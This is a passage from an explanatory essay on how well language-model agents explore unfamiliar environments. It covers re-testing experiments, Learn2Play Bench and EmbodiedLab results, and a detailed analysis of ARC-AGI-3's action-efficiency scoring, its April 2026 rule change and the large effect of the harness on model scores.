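On the artificial set, the three models that re-tested most had large exploration losses but chose almost perfectly among the few candidates they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the script, but its selection loss was 0.38, compared with the script's 0.23, because it often relied on a single high reading. All five models did worse than the script, but only by 0.11 to 0.25, and Karim and Keon had chosen the script's number of re-tests after seeing which worked best. The failures on GB1 were much more serious. DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates per campaign.

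The same three models still used half or more of their measurements for re-testing when every reading was exact, so noise was not the main reason for the excess. Giving them a running summary of the readings made little difference. Giving them a list of ten untried candidates sharply reduced re-testing in all three, and on GB1 it improved the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. Apparently, these two models could no longer generate new candidates on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a different remedy. Using its last round for re-tests recovered only about a quarter of its selection loss, since it had dozens of candidates with one reading each and only four measurements left.

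These agents had no tools and no memory beyond the record in the prompt. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models can usefully suggest what to try when the options have meaningful descriptions, an advantage that scrambled letters remove.

### The strongest models of late 2026

The finding that most models explore no better than random movement dates from 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 has since covered nearly 90% of the environments it was tested in, and two models solved all of Park and colleagues' grids. More recent tests still show a weakness, but they have to be harder to do so.

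*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work does not. Agents play each game five or ten times and carry over what they have learned. As in ARC-AGI-3, the rules are new to the agent, but these games are in text, so misread images cannot explain a low score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 80.1 for its best score and 61.0 over all episodes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 76.2 and 56.1 on the same measures.

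The best human player of each game reached 84.3 but averaged 53.5, so people found slightly better strategies but lost more reward while finding them. This comparison favours people because it takes the best of 21 to 30 players per game. The top three averaged 79.1, just below Claude Opus 5.5. In games that stayed the same from one episode to the next, the agents repeated themselves more than the top three players did. Those players also recovered better from setbacks. In 33% of cases, their very next attempt was their best so far, while the agents managed this in only 22%.

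An agent can enlarge its exploration gap by drawing a general rule too early. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 saw one combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Such a rule enlarges the gap in every later episode, however well the agent follows its rules.

Physical tasks also remain difficult. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), where agents must run experiments to find something out, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41.4% of 35 tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 35.7%. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 could control a robot arm when everything was in view, but did worse than a policy trained for the task when the arm had to search the table for a peg using only a camera on its wrist.

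The numbers for small models therefore don't apply to the strongest ones, though the strongest models still settle too early, if less severely. A single model's results also depend on the software used to run it. In *Learn2Play Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol's average best score was 57.0 with a general-purpose program for running agents and 74.3 with Codex, OpenAI's own program.

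## ARC-AGI-3: counting the actions needed to learn a new game

The software used to run a model can affect its score even more in games without text. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player gets no rules or stated goal and has to work out both by acting. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software used to run it.

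### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the controls are some or all of five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell, and the player has to find out what they do. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on ideas that need no schooling, such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

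Each game has several levels that share the same rules. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 holds out entire games, not just levels of a practised game as Procgen does. Twenty-five games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models, and calls these semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers. It keeps the last 55 for its competition. The designers deliberately gave the unpublished games different mechanics from the public ones, so the test is closer to extrapolation than to interpolation.

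The foundation paid members of the public to play games they had never seen, in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco, to set a human standard. About ten people tried each game, and it kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore describes groups of players, and most individuals do worse. For the public games, the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

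### The score

The score is called relative human action efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, then

level score = (h/a)²

An agent that needs as many actions as the human baseline scores 100% on a level, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A level that the agent never completes scores 0. On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the human count, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

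Only moves made in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour or simulate a thousand moves internally without adding to its count.

Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline in the first two levels, takes twice as many actions in the next two, and fails the last. Its score for the game is

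(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 32%

The total score is the average over all games. An agent that completed only the tutorial of every five-level game, using five times the human count of actions, would score 0.27%, about what the leading models scored at launch.

### Compared with regret

Relative human action efficiency, like regret, measures how far an agent falls short of a reference. Its reference is a person, and it counts actions, with no reward or discounting. Counting actions instead of discounted reward makes a large difference. In the T-maze, an agent that tries the wrong arm first needs 35 steps instead of 15. With a discount factor of 0.99, it still earns 82% of the best possible return, but if it were scored on actions with a baseline of 15, it would get (15/35)², or 18%.

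The score also differs from regret in using a ratio rather than a difference. Ten wasted actions reduce the score to 25% if the baseline is 10 actions, but only to 83% if it is 100.

The bigger change is in the reference policy. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the level, which already knows the rules. The people in San Francisco did not know them, and their counts include whatever they spent on finding out. The technical report also estimates an optimal playthrough, the fewest actions needed by someone who understands the game. Suppose this is 12 for some level, the human baseline is 30 and the agent takes 60. The agent's excess over the optimum splits in the usual way:

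60 − 12 = (30 − 12) + (60 − 30) = 18 + 30

The score ignores the first 18 actions an agent uses on learning the game and on imperfect play, because the human reference used 18 this way too. An agent can also beat the human reference, which would be impossible if the reference were the best policy.

Exploratory actions count against the score, so it resembles cumulative regret more than simple regret. But early levels carry less weight, so exploring in them lowers the score less. An agent that takes four times the human count in the first of five levels and matches the baseline in the other four scores 94%. A sensible agent would therefore experiment in the tutorial. OpenAI points out that the models aren't told how they will be scored, so they have no particular reason to plan this way.

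### The scoring change of April 2026

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best person's performance, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median person's performance and raised the cap to 115%.

One reason was luck. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make the lowest action count impossible to reach. For example, if ten people play the T-maze and half guess the right arm, five need 15 steps and five need 35. With the second-best person's 15 steps as the baseline, an agent that guesses wrong scores 18%. The baseline is now the median, taken as the upper of the two middle entries, so it is 35 and the same agent scores 100%. The other reason was that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% overall.

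The new baseline is stricter than "median person" suggests because it covers only people who completed the level and leaves out everyone who got stuck. It is more lenient where only two people finished, as in the last level of bp35, because the slower of the two sets the baseline.

ARC Prize's scoring documentation caps a level's score at 1.15, but the formula in the technical report caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of 1.32. Under either rule, a game's score can't exceed 100% or the weighted share of levels completed. A surplus on one level can now make up for a weak result on another, so ARC Prize's description of a 100% total as matching or beating the median on every level isn't quite right. For example, an agent that earns 115% on the first four of five levels can take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%.

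The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the models' launch scores under the original rule, and the April version of the technical report gives their scores under the revised rule.

| Model | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

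Neither change can lower the score for the same series of moves, so the fall in GPT-5.4's score must have another cause, perhaps a new run. The later scores below all date from after the change.

### From below 1% to 100%

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. This harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported results with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off.

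| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. Where both scores are known, it lists the higher one, so the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the adapter. The same list has Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, so still only a few companies have models that score near 100%.

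The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 7.8% score should be compared with 62.7%, not with the often-quoted 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The prompt also varies within the standard column. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize changed its prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, inviting models more explicitly to carry notes forward, and did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. The changed prompt seems unlikely to explain much of a rise from 1.5% to 81.2%.

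Systems built specially for the benchmark compete separately. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, and the grand prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed.

### The same model with and without its memory

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* drew attention to the harness. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

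ARC Prize initially argued that testing all models with the same setup was the fairest comparison. In September it ran GPT-6 Astra both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
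| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model is the same in every row, so the difference measures the effect of what it can remember. At maximum effort, its shortfall from a perfect score splits into

100 − 62.7 = (100 − 98.6) + (98.6 − 62.7) = 1.4 + 35.9

The reference policy here is the same model with a better memory, much as the T-maze agent with a memory was the reference for the agent without one. Nearly all of the shortfall arises because the standard harness does not provide this memory.

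"Memory" still covers both the private reasoning and the summarised record, and the last row suggests that preserving the reasoning does not explain all of the gain. The adapter raised that model's score by 61.5 points, although its reasoning is listed as "none". If that means the model did no private reasoning, there was none to preserve, and most of the gain must come from how the adapter handles the record of the game. A test with only one of the two settings switched on would check this. ARC Prize also bases each score on a single run, so small differences within a column mean little.

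More reasoning mostly helped in the standard harness and hardly mattered in the adapter. This makes sense if the extra effort went into reworking what the model had already understood. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, costing $17,332 instead of $26,098 at the maximum.

The standard harness score is fairer for comparing models with each other, because every company's model gets the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a generally intelligent system should cope with those conditions. But the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions under which people set the baseline, which makes its score fairer for comparing models with people.

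A harness can also contain strategies for particular games. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one using three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize takes the tr87 result as evidence that models read the grid well enough for misread images not to be what limits them, though the result shows this for only one game. The bp35 result shows that a harness, like a trained agent, can fail to generalise.

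### Finding the rules and using them

The technical report distinguishes between exploration (learning how a game works) and execution (carrying out a plan), but the score counts the actions for both together. Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 actions. One agent experiments for 50 actions and then solves the level in 10. Another learns the rules in 10 actions but needs 50 more to solve the level. Both take 60 actions and score 25%. If each agent played the same level again, the difference would show, because the first would need about 10 actions and the second about 50.

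Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. In games they could solve, the strongest models did not need many more actions than people, contrary to what ARC Prize expected of AI systems before launch. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a model that understands the rules generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This suggests that earlier models failed because they did not discover the rules.

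The test's cut-off could explain part of the pattern. An agent that understands a game but plays it very inefficiently is stopped at five times the human action count, so it looks the same as one that understood nothing. But the cut-off cannot explain why Astra did better than the baseline on nearly every level.

Recordings of earlier models give more direct evidence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 of them, with other models doing a first analysis and people checking the findings. The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 knew after four steps that one key rotated a container, and after six that another dipped it in paint, but it never concluded that it should rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce the pattern in the corner. Both models also mistook new games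 for familiar ones, such as when GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the ball game Breakout.

"Discovering the rules" therefore covers two steps, observing what happens and drawing the right conclusion from it. In cd82, the model had made some of the crucial observations. Exploring more of the grid might not have helped it, and its exploration gap could have been small, because that gap is measured as if the agent knew everything that follows from its observations.

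A model can even complete a level while working from the wrong rules. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on targets. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) makes the same point about a smaller model, and adds that checking a hypothesis uses actions, which lowers the score. An agent that had tested its theory in the first level of ka59 would have scored slightly lower there but might have solved the second.

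Choosing actions to test a theory is active learning, and some harnesses require the model to do part of this. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), the model writes a program that simulates the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.5, this approach scored 58.12% on the public games and fully solved 15 of the 25. The paper proposes keeping several competing theories and choosing actions that would show which one is false.

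*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent with text notes, completed all 183 public levels without having to keep such a simulation. It used 41% fewer actions than the human baselines combined. The same model scored 13.3% on these games in the official harness. The games were already public when OpenAI released the model, so these results are no substitute for a held-out test.

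Comparing public and semi-private scores would be one way to check for such exposure, but ARC Prize gives conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its technical report describes the public games as easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The public games being easier could explain this gap, but so could some prior exposure to them, and the scores alone cannot separate the two.

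### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove this. The games have a narrow format, with deterministic rules and a fixed goal, and the foundation says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Both restrictions also make the score possible. If a game involved chance, a low action count might be luck, and ARC Prize would need many runs instead of one. If a task had no fixed end, ARC Prize would not know when to stop counting actions.

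The measure also counts only actions, not the computation behind them. Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost about $315 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. An agent that computes a lot but makes few moves scores well, so the measure suits situations where actions are expensive or risky and computation is inexpensive.
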